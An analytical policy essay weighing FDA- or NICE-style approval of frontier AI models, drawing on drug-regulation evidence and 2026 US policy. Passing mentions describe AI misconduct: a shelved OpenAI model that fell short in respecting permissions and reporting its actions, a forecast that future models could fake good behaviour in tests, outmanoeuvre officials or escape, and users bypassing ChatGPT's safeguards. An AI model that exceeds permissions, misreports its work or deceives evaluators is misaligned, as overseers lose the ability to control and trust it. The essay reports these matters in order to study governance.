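Training a frontier model is easier to notice than testing one, because training takes an enormous amount of computing power, which data centre owners can detect. If training comes to need less computing power, it will be harder to notice. A developer might also move to a country with weaker rules, and a model trained there could still do harm everywhere. But countries do not always compete to have the weakest rules. European drug regulation was long less demanding than American regulation, and Europe moved towards the American standard.

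Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out requiring approval for frontier AI. The conditions may not exist yet, but governments helped create them for medicines and could do so again. The first US federal drug law, in 1906, let the government remove products only after they were on sale, and the power to refuse a new drug came three decades later. AI regulators could likewise start with registration and incident reports and learn from them. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning gradually is a poor plan if an early mistake could be catastrophic.

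### What the United States did in 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up tests of AI models but gave the government no power to block their release (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Agencies were to develop a classified way of measuring how good models are at cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. A draft had allowed 90 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, but industry representatives argued that this would slow releases.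 The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence.

A developer can therefore decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for the US Congress, points out that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Developers who do take part can't read the standard in advance, because the threshold is classified. The NSA's director helps to set the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments and that the government keep the final decision.

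Even a perfect version of this process would address only part of the safety question. A test of hacking ability shows what a model can do, but not how likely anyone is to use it for an attack, how well the developer's safeguards would hold, or how much risk the public should accept.

Within weeks the government also used something close to a veto. When Anthropic moved to widen access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using them. Anthropic found the rule so hard to apply that it shut the models down, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group that opposes FDA-style approval. Fable returned some weeks later with new safeguards that limit its abilities and pass more requests to weaker models. OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request. Cato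 complains that nobody outside the government knew what would count as safe enough. A developer facing such a veto can't tell which tests would help it win approval, so the veto does little to improve testing.

OpenAI came closer to safety-only approval when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. After testing the model, the company was worried about whether it would follow users' instructions and stay within its permissions. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said the model had improved at sustained work on difficult tasks but still fell short in respecting permissions and reporting back on its actions, according to 凤凰网. The company held the model back because it was not safe enough, even though it was in some ways more useful.

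The episode somewhat supports the idea that regulators can test for safety. Catastrophes are too rare for testers to count, but AI agents may exceed their permissions often enough, and a regulator could limit how often they do so. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the results. It could have lowered the standard, and its competitors did not have to meet it. Hinton wants somebody outside the company to decide.

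### Safe enough for what?

The main objection to safety-only approval is that nobody can judge whether a model is "safe enough" without knowing what benefit would justify the risk. Doctors accept hair loss and nausea from a cancer drug that they would never accept from a headache pill, and the FDA judges drugs the same way. A regulator that could not consider benefits would have no reason to approve a model that carried any risk, since refusing would always be safer.

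Fable shows how hard it is to leave benefit out of a decision about safety. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, or help the hospital fix the flaws first. Safeguards that block the criminal will sometimes block the hospital too. The safest setting would refuse every question about software security. Anthropic and the government settled on a looser one, and the only good reason to do so is that people benefit from the answers. The executive order gives trusted partners early access partly for the same reason. They are less likely to misuse a model, but they also have a lot to gain from using it before attackers do.

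The objection has little force against a model that gives people no dangerous abilities they don't already have with existing tools. For more dangerous models, a defender of safety-only approval can propose following the rule for nuclear reactors, with a legislature weighing the benefits of frontier AI once and setting a risk limit for the regulator to apply. This fits well with Hinton's position, since he thinks AI is worth having and wants developers to make it safe. The limit would need regular revision, because a risk worth taking when only one model can do a job is no longer worth taking once a safer model can do it.

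A limit for each model also leaves the number of models open. Suppose the law accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe from each model, and developers release 20 models in a year, all of them exactly at the limit. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)²⁰ ≈ 1/500

If the other 19 models do only what the first could already do, the public has accepted 20 times the risk in return for little more than competition on price. A regulator that required comparative benefit would reject most of them. A safety-only regulator could cap the total risk instead, but then it would have to decide which developers get a share. If it approved models in the order they applied, it might have no room left for a much better model in December. If it auctioned the shares, they would go to the companies that expected the most profit. To give them to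 the models that would do the most good, it would have to compare benefits after all.

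## The case against approval before release

Opponents of approval would let developers release models without permission and would deal with harm by other means. Many of them work for free-market research groups and want faster innovation. But some fear that AI could take over the world, and think that keeping models from the public makes this more likely.

### Harm that nobody counts

A regulator can err by approving a product that hurts people or by holding back one that would have helped them. When an approved drug kills someone, the family can complain, and there is often a lawsuit. People who die waiting for a drug rarely know that it exists, and critics of the FDA call them the "invisible graveyard". Alexander Schmidt, a former FDA commissioner, said he could not find one case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency's failure to approve a drug, while hearings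 criticising its approvals were too frequent to count. Pandolfi quotes the remark in *The Invisible Graveyard* to show that officials have a built-in reason to delay. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* points out that faster approval could cause hundreds more deaths and still be right if it saved thousands of lives.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay from May 2026, applies this reasoning to AI. A frontier model can help to read scans, design drugs and find security flaws, so delaying it could slow progress across the whole economy. Models also go out of date quickly. If they last 10 to 15 months, as the essay estimates, a three-month review would use up 20% to 30% of that time.

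But officials do not always prefer delay. In 1988 more than 1,000 AIDS patients and activists, who knew what treatments they were missing, protested outside the FDA. The agency later approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm without its advisers' support. An AI developer loses revenue every week it waits and can afford lobbyists, so an AI regulator would probably hear many complaints about delay.

### What the drug studies can show

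Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, tried to count the people harmed when useful drugs are approved late and when dangerous ones are approved at all. For delay, Gieringer took the fall in American death rates from diseases such as stroke and tuberculosis between 1950 and 1977, and asked doctors and pharmacologists how much of it was due to new drugs. If new drugs save a certain number of lives each year, a year's delay leads to roughly that many deaths. The FDA was then taking 8 to 19 months to approve important drugs, which by this reasoning led to between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths per decade. For dangerous drugs, Gieringer compared drug disasters in the United States with those in other developed countries, where rules were looser. American caution seemed to prevent about 5,000 deaths and serious injuries per decade, or 10,000 at most.

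The gap is large, but the first figure is a hypothetical estimate rather than a count of actual deaths. Most of the lives saved came from drugs approved before 1962, when the FDA was fairly quick. Gieringer estimated how many deaths later delays would cause if later drugs were equally good and every delay postponed all of a drug's benefits. The two figures also have different baselines. He compared the harm from delay with no review at all, but the benefit of FDA review with reviews in other countries. Correcting this might not reverse the result, since government auditors had found reviews 6 to 18 months shorter in four out of five foreign countries. But the comparison doesn't show what would happen if nobody reviewed drugs.

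Critics' favourite example is beta blockers, a class of heart drugs. In November 1981 the FDA approved timolol, a beta blocker, for preventing second heart attacks, seven months after a published study suggested that it could save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year. Gieringer estimates that the seven-month delay led to 4,000 to 5,800 deaths. Counting the delay from 1974, when earlier evidence appeared, raises the estimate to between 45,000 and 70,000. Both estimates assume that doctors would have acted on the evidence at once. But another beta blocker, propranolol, was already on the American market, and doctors could legally have prescribed it for the same purpose. Few did, perhaps because the FDA had not approved that use.

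*Testing times* (Abraham and Davis, 2006) calls the harm caused by another beta blocker, practolol, the first British drug disaster after thalidomide. According to Hansard, a health minister told Parliament that sales had amounted to about 250,000 patient-years of treatment. Gieringer says the side effects came to light only after use on that scale, so tests before approval would probably have missed them. American patients avoided these side effects because the drug was never sold in the United States. A country that waits can learn from problems found elsewhere, but nobody would have found this one if every country had waited.

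The economist Sam Peltzman had reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s. He estimated that the 1962 law requiring proof of efficacy cost consumers $350–450 million and brought them only $100 million in benefits. But he attributed the entire fall in new drugs to the law, although the fall began months before the law took effect and also happened abroad. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2022) adds that people waiting for a drug may turn to unsafe or useless treatments that the FDA does not control, a harm that such studies tend to leave out.

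Later studies of faster approval are more useful because they compare two versions of the same system. Philipson and Sun examined laws under which drug companies paid fees and the FDA reviewed drugs more quickly. They valued the gain from faster review at $18–31 billion and the loss of safety at no more than $5.6–16.6 billion, so even the smallest estimated gain exceeded the largest estimated loss.

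*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) examines accelerated approval, in which the FDA lets a drug onto the market on early signs of benefit and requires confirmatory trials later. Between 2012 and 2020, about 179,000 people on Medicare, the US programme for older people, got early access to cancer drugs for 90 uses. They gained an estimated 76,164 years of life, but three of the uses accounted for 68% of that gain. Forty-one uses produced no gain, and four seem to have shortened lives. Waiting for full proof would therefore have greatly harmed patients in only a few of the 90 uses.

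Regulators can partly tell in advance which drugs will bring larger gains. Drugs that the FDA chose for priority review gave patients a median gain of 0.175 quality-adjusted life years, compared with 0.007 for drugs under standard review, according to *Special FDA designations for drug development*. The priority-review drugs were also twice as likely to need label changes later.

### Putting the wait into the appraisal

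This research shows that patients can die because of delays, which is a reason for an appraisal body to count the harm done by waiting, though none of it shows that medicines would do more good without approval. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* gives an example from pancreatic cancer. Drug trials normally allow a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will appear to work. An analysis that also counted the harm of rejecting a good drug would allow 23.9% to 27.8%, since the patients have little time and few alternatives.

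*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* itself demands that any safety evaluation count the benefits that a delay postpones. That is a demand for a broader appraisal. A review of an AI model is worth its delay when

reduction in the probability of catastrophe × loss from the catastrophe > months of delay × added benefit per month

People can go on using the old model during the review, so a delay loses only the extra benefit of the new one. If that is $10 billion, as before, spread over a year, a one-month review costs about $830 million. The review is worth that if it lowers the probability of a $100 trillion pandemic by at least 1 in 120,000. An assessor who wrongly counted the whole $1 trillion benefit of having AI would require a reduction of 1 in 1,200. Essays about delay make the same mistake when they list everything AI can do for medicine and count all of it as lost to one late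 release.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes a bolder argument about the harm of delay. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die without some great advance in medicine. He finds that, for people who already exist, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Anyone who also cares about the generations that a catastrophe would prevent will accept much less risk. Yet in many of his models the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which is roughly when an approval body would review a model. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

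Delay is a stronger objection to a comparative benefit test than to approval based on safety alone. Showing that hospitals do better with a new model takes longer than checking whether it will help somebody write a computer virus, and the developer may have a newer model by the time the hospital results are in.

### Finding the benefits by using the model

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the US Federal Trade Commission, told Politico that a laboratory can teach us only so much about a technology that people will use in many different settings (article republished by Encode, an AI policy group). If developers and officials cannot list a model's uses, they cannot prove the benefits of those uses before release. Approving uses one at a time can also keep many of a product's functions off the market. A program that reads chest X-rays can identify 124 findings abroad but is authorised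 for only five in the United States, according to RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026).

However, a developer would only have to prove enough benefits to outweigh the risk, not find every one. For a fairly safe model, a few well-measured uses might be enough. The argument is stronger against requiring a comparison with existing models, because the new model's advantage may lie in a use that nobody has tried, and a limited trial in chosen hospitals or schools would miss it.

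Use also reveals dangers. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* reports that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite thorough testing, and that Microsoft's Bing chatbot made threats. If testers cannot predict what people will do with a model, they may miss its worst uses as well as its best. That is a reason to release models in stages, as Marcus proposes, and watch them closely. But as Semafor notes, learning from mistakes will not satisfy anyone who shares Tegmark's fear that even one mistake may be too many.

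### What else a gatekeeper might want

An official who can block a release can ask for something in return for approving it. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, argues that Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War would have looked very different if the government could have held up all the company's commercial releases. The James Madison Institute warns that China turned a registration process for AI models into a licensing system, and that its government now decides which AI products people can use and what content those products may produce. According to the summary in ThinkTankWeekly's *AI Pre-Approval Proposal Could Hand Washington a Kill Switch* (2026), a May 2026 Cato analysis called approval a potential "kill switch" over speech and innovation.

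Within weeks the White House had used export controls against Anthropic. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* concluded that outsiders did not know whether the motive was national security, disdain for the company, or both. The Center for American Progress, a progressive group that seldom agrees with Cato, saw the move as an implicit threat to every developer of frontier models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration decided in August not to publish its new framework for reviewing models, so the public does not know which models it covers, what the thresholds are, or who gets early access.

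These events are good evidence that governments may abuse such power, but weaker evidence against an approval law, because the United States did not have one. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, opposes FDA-style approval but thinks the informal version may be worse. Under a law, officials would have to publish their reasons, companies could appeal, and Congress would limit the agency's powers. A government without such a law can still pressure a developer through contracts and export controls.

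The free-speech objection is specific to the United States, where the First Amendment generally bars the government from requiring permission to publish. Castro regards AI models as information products, closer to books or software than to pills, and would punish unlawful uses afterwards, as courts do with fraud and defamation. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* argues that most current proposals restrict content and would fail in court. But some things a model can do, such as breaking into a computer, go beyond speech. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute raises the free-speech problem but accepts that some safety rules could probably avoid it. The Cato Institute, commenting on a bill that relies on outside auditors, suggests limiting the standards to a short list of catastrophic harms and keeping them content-neutral.

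A safety test could follow that advice, but this would be harder for a benefit test, because an official deciding whether a model's answers are valuable enough must judge their content. For example, a government might see no value in a model that mainly writes satire about it, even if readers value the model highly.

### When only the company has the model

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay from AI Futures, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, makes an argument that doesn't depend on distrust of government. Its author is worried about a takeover by AI, or by a few people who control it, and reasons as follows:

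1. A company uses a new model internally before the public gets it, including to do AI research.
2. That model helps to build a more capable successor. Its own goals shape the successor's goals, so a model with bad goals can pass them on.
3. Eventually a successor is capable of taking over. By then it may be able to fake good behaviour in tests, outmanoeuvre the officials who want to stop it, or escape. Competitive pressure will also favour releasing it.
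4. A check just before public release therefore comes too late. The dangerous step was letting the earlier model run the research.
5. Meanwhile, each delay in public release leaves outsiders further behind. They understand less about what is coming, and have weaker tools for studying safety and defending themselves.

The author concludes that nobody should delay public deployment without also slowing development and internal use. At the time, Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for four months without releasing it to the public. Helen Toner of Georgetown University similarly told Politico that many of the most worrying risks come from internal use and that barriers to release would lengthen the time outsiders go without access. Even public release doesn't give outsiders the same access as insiders. In June, Anthropic's researchers were using Fable to automate much of their work, but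 its safeguards stopped customers from using it to develop frontier AI, according to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*.

The author concedes that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, but is unsure about the medium term. Public release also lets rival companies use the model for their own research, which speeds up the race. The author calls this "plausibly the biggest downside" of release, and is "far from confident" that policies which delay release do net harm. Steps 2 and 3 are also forecasts, though someone who rejects them can still accept step 5.

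The argument strengthens Carpenter and Ezell's doubts about approval that covers only public release. It is much weaker against a rule that also covers internal use, as a comparative benefit test would if "deployment" has the broad meaning given earlier. The author would even prefer companies to release models that can automate AI research before using them for it. A regulator would find a rule on internal use hard to enforce, because outsiders can see a public release but not what a company's researchers are running.

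### Permitted unless proven dangerous

In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Ben Brooks argues that the law should by default permit open models, which anyone can download and modify. Brooks is a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and used to lead public policy at the AI company Stability AI. He would let regulators restrict a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure could address, and they would have to weigh proven risks against benefits to decide what was unacceptable. Otherwise, he fears, everyone will depend on a few companies whose models they cannot inspect or adapt.

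Like supporters of a comparative test, Brooks wants to weigh benefit against risk, but he puts the burden of proof on the regulator.

| What the evidence shows | Comparative benefit test | Brooks's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Added benefits clearly exceed added risks | Release | Release |
| Risks clearly exceed benefits | Block | Block, unless a cheaper measure would work |
| Nobody can tell | Block | Release |

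The last row may be the usual case for a frontier model. Brooks replies that we would not restrict electricity or the web without specific evidence of harm. In 2025, he thought even the best models gave criminals only a negligible advantage. Castro quotes a 2026 statement by Anthropic that frontier models may now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. That evidence should count under Brooks's own rule.

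Brooks's rule is also riskiest for open models, the ones he most wants to protect, because, as he acknowledges, they may be impossible to withdraw. Özcan, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, calls each new open model an uncontrolled experiment on the public, unless people first agree on when openness is justified. The best open models are about six months behind the best closed ones, according to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, so for now the public gets some warning. Brooks wants open models at the frontier, which would remove that warning. Castro says that blocking American models achieves little because foreign open models will soon offer the same abilities, but hospitals and banks could repair a lot of software in six months.

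The burden of proof can also be split. The developer has the model and most of the data, so the law can require it to produce evidence even if the regulator must prove the case for a ban. Brooks accepts something close to this. If necessary, he would require developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share it with a government institute, and record why they decided to go ahead. The regulator would see the evidence but could stop the release only by proving danger.

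### What opponents would do instead

**Voluntary testing** is the most common proposal. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed with Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind to test their models before deployment. Castro wants Congress to give the centre more money. *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball, 2026) describes a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, for a voluntary process in which the government can "kick the tires". Toner thinks early access to Mythos, even without a veto, could have helped the US cybersecurity agency protect power companies and other critical services from the model. But a careless developer can decline to take part, as it can under Trump's executive order, and if the government punishes it for declining, the process is no longer voluntary.

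**Liability** makes developers pay for harm after it happens, so officials don't have to predict the harm. Ball concedes that liability fails for catastrophes that would bankrupt the developer. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that fear of lawsuits may also lead a company to hold back a public release while still using the model internally, where there is no direct harm to sue over.

**Monitoring and warnings** are an alternative to giving regulators a veto over release. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, worries that official approval could make people less watchful after release, when developers should still be monitoring and changing their models. Gieringer proposed a similar system for medicines in 1985, under which patients could buy drugs that the FDA had not approved, with a clear warning, while doctors and officials watched for side effects. But Gieringer allowed that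 antibiotics might need tighter control, because one patient's overuse breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people. Frontier models raise the same problem, because a warning reaches the user but not the people the user might harm.

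## What NICE's decisions have done for health in England

Most arguments about approving AI models draw on the FDA's record, but a comparative benefit test would be more like NICE's work. NICE began work in 1999, and many other countries have copied its methods. If its comparisons have made people in England healthier, that is a reason to try something similar for AI. However, the first study to add up the results found that patients gained less health from the drugs NICE recommended than the NHS could have produced by spending the same money on other care.

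### Adding up twenty years of new drugs

NICE appraised 332 drugs between 2000 and 2020 and recommended 276, or 83%. *Population-health impact of new drugs* (Naci, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) analysed 183 of the recommended drugs, all of which NICE had first appraised within five years of their licence. It calculated each drug's net health benefit, as in the heart tablet example, and multiplied it by the number of patients who took the drug.

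The figures for QALYs gained and extra cost per patient came mostly from NICE's own documents. Both are forecasts that NICE's committees accepted at the time, and nobody has checked them against what happened to the patients.

The number of patients was harder to find, because the NHS has no central record of prescriptions that covers both hospitals and family doctors. The researchers bought sales figures from IQVIA, a health data company, and divided the quantity sold by a standard daily dose to get the total days of treatment. They then divided that total by the average length of treatment. For example, if pharmacies sold 36.5 million daily doses of a drug that patients took for a year, the estimate would be 100,000 patients. When a drug had several uses, the researchers used surveys of prescribers in European countries to help split the total among them.

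They estimated that 19.8 million patients had received the drugs and gained 3.75 million QALYs, at an extra cost to the NHS of £75.1 billion. To find the health given up elsewhere, they used the UK health department's figure of £15,000 per QALY:

£75.1 billion ÷ £15,000 ≈ 5.00 million QALYs

The net result was a loss of 1.25 million QALYs.

Cancer drugs did worst, with a net loss of 0.87 million QALYs, while drugs for infections, eye diseases and a mixed group of other conditions together produced a net gain of 0.36 million. The median ICER was £30,000 for cancer drugs and about £6,500 for drugs against infections. In 2010 NICE recommended trastuzumab for advanced stomach cancer at £43,206 per QALY. If the same money would have produced one QALY per £15,000 elsewhere, other patients lost 2.88 QALYs for each one the cancer patients gained.

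NICE also became more generous over time. The median ICER of the drugs it recommended rose from about £21,500 in 2000–2004 to about £28,600 in 2015–2020. Naci and colleagues calculate that the new drugs' extra costs would have had to be a median of 42% lower for the drugs to improve the nation's health.

### The break-even point

The totals also give the average price the NHS paid for a year of health from these drugs:

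£75.1 billion ÷ 3.75 million QALYs ≈ £20,000 per QALY

The drugs improved the nation's health only if a QALY elsewhere in the NHS cost more than that. Nothing else in the calculation has to change for the result to change sign:

| Cost of producing a QALY elsewhere | QALYs given up | Net effect on health |
|---|---|---|
| £8,000 | 9.4 million | −5.6 million |
| £15,000 | 5.0 million | −1.25 million |
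| £20,000 | 3.75 million | about 0 |
| £30,000 | 2.5 million | +1.25 million |

If the researchers overestimated how many people took a drug, they overestimated its benefits and its costs in the same proportion. Errors in how they divided patients among a drug's uses matter more. When they assumed that doctors prescribed each drug only for its most cost-effective use, the total became positive.

The break-even price of £20,000 was also the bottom of NICE's range throughout those years, so on average NICE approved drugs at about the price its rule allowed. If the NHS can produce a QALY for £15,000, the rule set the price too high, and most of the loss would have happened even if NICE had applied the rule more carefully.

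### What a QALY costs elsewhere in the NHS

Economists at the University of York arrived at the £15,000 figure by comparing spending and death rates across 152 local health areas in England. Sicker areas get more money, so a simple comparison could make spending look useless or even harmful. They therefore used statistical methods to isolate differences in spending that did not result from differences in health.

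They then had to convert deaths into QALYs, which also account for pain, disability and mental illness. They had usable death data for only 11 of 23 disease categories, and for those they assumed that extra spending reduces the whole burden of illness in the same proportion as it reduces early deaths. They assumed that spending works similarly well in the other 12.

*The cost-per-QALY threshold in England* (Zamora and Towse, 2023) shows how much such assumptions matter. The York team's estimate for 2007–08 fell from £18,317 per QALY in its early work to £12,936 later. Much of the difference comes from how the team allocated spending that its model had not assigned to any disease. Zamora and Towse found several plausible sets of assumptions that put the cost per QALY between £20,000 and £30,000, in which case the new drugs would have had no net effect on health or improved it.

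The York economists have defended their figure. In *Sampson and Cookson’s commentary*, Claxton, Lomas and colleagues report that clinical and policy experts examined the main assumptions and found them, if anything, cautious, so the true cost is probably lower. Their more recent estimates are nearer £8,000 per QALY. The estimates are all below £20,000, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because largely the same people produced them and used the same method to convert deaths into QALYs.

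The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), which represents drug companies, rejects the study's conclusion. Jordan, in *Is investing in medicines harming the health of the UK population?*, makes several objections on its behalf:

- **Inflation.** The £15,000 is in 2016 prices and would be £19,085 in the prices of late 2024. But the NHS bought the drugs in the study by 2020, and more than half of the appraisals date from 2015 or later, so 2016 prices are roughly right.
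- **Rebates.** Drug companies paid £6.5 billion back to the NHS between 2019 and 2023, and the study leaves rebates out. Even if the whole sum came off the £75.1 billion, the NHS would have given up about 4.6 million QALYs to gain 3.75 million.
- **The Treasury's figure.** The UK Treasury values a QALY at £70,000 when it judges public projects. That is an estimate of what a year of health is worth to people, whereas £15,000 is an estimate of what the NHS pays to produce one. If both are right, the government should give the NHS more money, and the NHS should spend it first on whatever produces health most cheaply.
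- **Cuts that nobody makes.** Jordan says the NHS does not usually stop other services when it starts paying for a new drug.

Chris Sampson of the Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, sets out the last and most serious objection in *There is no evidence that NICE approvals cause harm* (Academic Health Economists' Blog, 2025). NICE's approval of a drug can harm other patients only if local health bodies fund the drug, doctors prescribe it, and those bodies then spend less on something else. Sampson points out that the researchers observed only the approvals and the prescriptions. The £15,000 figure also comes from historical differences between areas, which may not predict what managers cut when a new drug arrives, since they might cut the services that do the least good.

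Sampson is right that nobody has observed the 5 million lost QALYs, but he goes too far in saying that there is no evidence of harm. The NHS has to fund what NICE recommends from a fixed budget, which can harm other patients without closing a clinic. Ed Wilson, a health economist at the University of Exeter, told the Science Media Centre (*expert reaction to reports from Politico*) that other patients typically lose out through delayed or deferred treatment. The York estimates are indirect evidence of how much health these patients lose, and Sampson offers no better figure.

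Outside experts mostly accepted the study. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at population health displacement versus benefits*, the cardiologist Amitava Banerjee called it rigorous and noted that only 8% of the appraisals concerned vascular disease, although heart disease and stroke were among the leading causes of death. Daniel Howdon, a health economist at Leeds who had previously written with one of the study's authors, said that nobody had produced a better estimate of the opportunity cost, and that the patients who lose out are real even though nobody can identify them.

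Critics of the FDA say much the same about people who die waiting for a drug. NICE's record suggests that approving a drug can also lead to unnoticed deaths if the NHS pays too much for it.

A net loss therefore seems more likely than a net gain, but its size is uncertain. The break-even point is only a third above the health department's figure, and the assumptions behind that figure could easily be wrong by that much.

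### England without NICE

The study compares buying the recommended drugs with spending the money on other care. Without NICE, though, the NHS might have bought the same drugs at higher prices, along with others that NICE rejected. So even if the loss of 1.25 million QALYs were certain, it would not prove that England would have been healthier without NICE.

Naci and colleagues left out every drug that NICE turned down, so their total omits any health the NHS saved by refusing them. In evidence for the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Innovation in the NHS* (2026), NICE's chief executive, Jonathan Benger, said, for example, that NICE had refused some dementia drugs because they brought too little benefit for their cost and paying for them would have taken money from better services. But governments have sometimes bought rejected drugs anyway. Between 2011 and 2016, the NHS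 spent £1.3 billion through the Cancer Drugs Fund on cancer drugs that NICE had not recommended.

NICE says it now recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates, about 70 a year. This could mean that its standard is easy to meet, or that companies cut their prices until they meet it. Benger told the Lords that commercial negotiations often bring a drug down to a cost-effective price. The study's costs already include these discounts, but it cannot show how much more the NHS would have paid without an appraisal. The discounts are usually confidential, and NICE refused the researchers' request for some of the QALY figures it had blacked out. Benger also pointed to the much higher drug prices in the United States, which has no national appraisal body. This is weak evidence for NICE's case, since American health care differs in many other ways.

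Another of NICE's original purposes was to end "postcode prescribing", in which patients could get a drug in one area but not the next. The duty to fund recommended drugs now applies across England. This makes access fairer even if total health stays the same, so a total of QALYs would not measure the gain.

NICE has probably been less successful at keeping out drugs that do little good. Naci and colleagues report that most new cancer drugs have no evidence that they prolong life when NICE assesses them, and that most never acquire it. In its models, NICE often assumes a long-term benefit based on surrogate end points such as tumour shrinkage. If those assumptions are too optimistic, the estimate of 3.75 million QALYs gained is too high.

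The study may also undercount benefits, because it stops in 2020. A drug's price often falls by more than 90% when its patent expires, and patients go on benefiting for decades. Only 35 of the 183 drugs had cheaper copies by 2020, and allowing for their lower prices changed the result little. Claxton and colleagues cite research finding that later savings do not make up for the earlier high prices, but this research also depends on the disputed cost of a QALY.

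Opponents of requiring approval for AI would probably ask first how long patients wait for NICE. The available figures mostly cover whether medicines reach England, and none of those cited here measures the time between a medicine's licence and NICE's guidance, which is the delay that an appraisal itself could cause. Jordan reports that England fell from first to ninth in Europe for the availability of new medicines in under ten years. *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* (2026) cites industry figures on medicines launched anywhere in the world between 2012 and 2021. Of these, 85% were available in the United States, 61% in Germany and 59% in the UK. Germany lets companies sell medicines before it appraises them, yet its share was almost the same as the UK's, so waiting for an appraisal may not be the main reason medicines are missing. Companies may prefer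 to launch late, or not at all, in countries that pay less.

### Raising the threshold for a trade deal

NICE did not formally raise its range of £20,000 to £30,000 between its founding and 2026, but it made large exceptions. After criticism for rejecting cancer drugs, it began accepting up to £50,000 per QALY in 2009 for drugs that extended life for dying patients. Charlton, Lomas and Mitchell (2022), in *NICE's new methods*, report an estimate that drugs approved under this exception gave such patients 12,401 QALYs a year between 2009 and 2011, and caused other patients to lose between 18,330 and 27,496. According to Naci and colleagues, surveys of the British public have found no support for giving dying people priority, although a society might reasonably choose to do so. NICE replaced the exception in 2022 with the extra weight it now gives to severe conditions.

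According to pharmaphorum's *NICE contribution to the cost per QALY threshold debate?*, officials arrived at the £15,000 figure in 2016 by adjusting York's estimate of about £13,000 for inflation during a review of vaccine spending. The health department adopted the figure, but the government decided against using it for vaccines, according to *Resource allocation in public sector programmes*. NICE kept its higher range for medicines.

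On 1 December 2025 the government announced that the range would rise to £25,000–£35,000 as part of a trade deal with the United States. Britain also agreed to reduce the rebates that drug companies pay and to raise spending on new medicines from 0.3% to 0.6% of GDP by 2036. In return, the United States would exempt British medicines and medical devices from tariffs for at least three years.

Ministers had no power to set NICE's threshold, so the government changed the law. Since 24 March 2026, they have been able to direct NICE to use a particular standard threshold. The UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* also ended NICE's duty to consult the public on changes that follow from such a direction. For medicines already under appraisal, NICE planned to add £5,000 to the highest ICER the committee had been willing to accept.

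Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026), in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*, object that the change was not based on new evidence about opportunity cost. They ask why analysts should measure costs and benefits so carefully if governments set the threshold through trade negotiations.

The new power can be defended on democratic grounds. The Office of Health Economics argues in *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold* that elected ministers should arguably set the threshold, since it can also reflect aims such as investment and growth, but that they should use evidence and leave NICE's methods alone. AstraZeneca, which had paused a £200 million expansion in Cambridge over medicine prices, announced £300 million of British investment in April 2026, which its chief executive attributed to the deal. But voters cannot easily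 judge the deal, because the government has not published its assessment of the effects. Benger told the Lords in June 2026 that he had not seen the assessment either.

NICE expects the higher range to let it recommend three to five more medicines a year. Benger gave the example of givinostat, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease that affects boys. NICE approved it near the top of the new range and would very probably have had to refuse it under the old one. In November 2026 the ABPI estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). That estimate counts only the patients who could gain, so it doesn't show whether others lose more health than these patients gain.

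The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE medicines thresholds* reports widely varying estimates of the cost. The health secretary suggested about £1 billion, the government's independent forecaster projected £3.3 billion by 2028–29, and Karl Claxton of York expected the higher threshold alone to eventually cost about £5 billion a year. The health department told the journal that the money would come from a budget increase it had already received. Ministers can therefore say they are not cutting services, but the NHS could have spent that money on shortening waiting lists.

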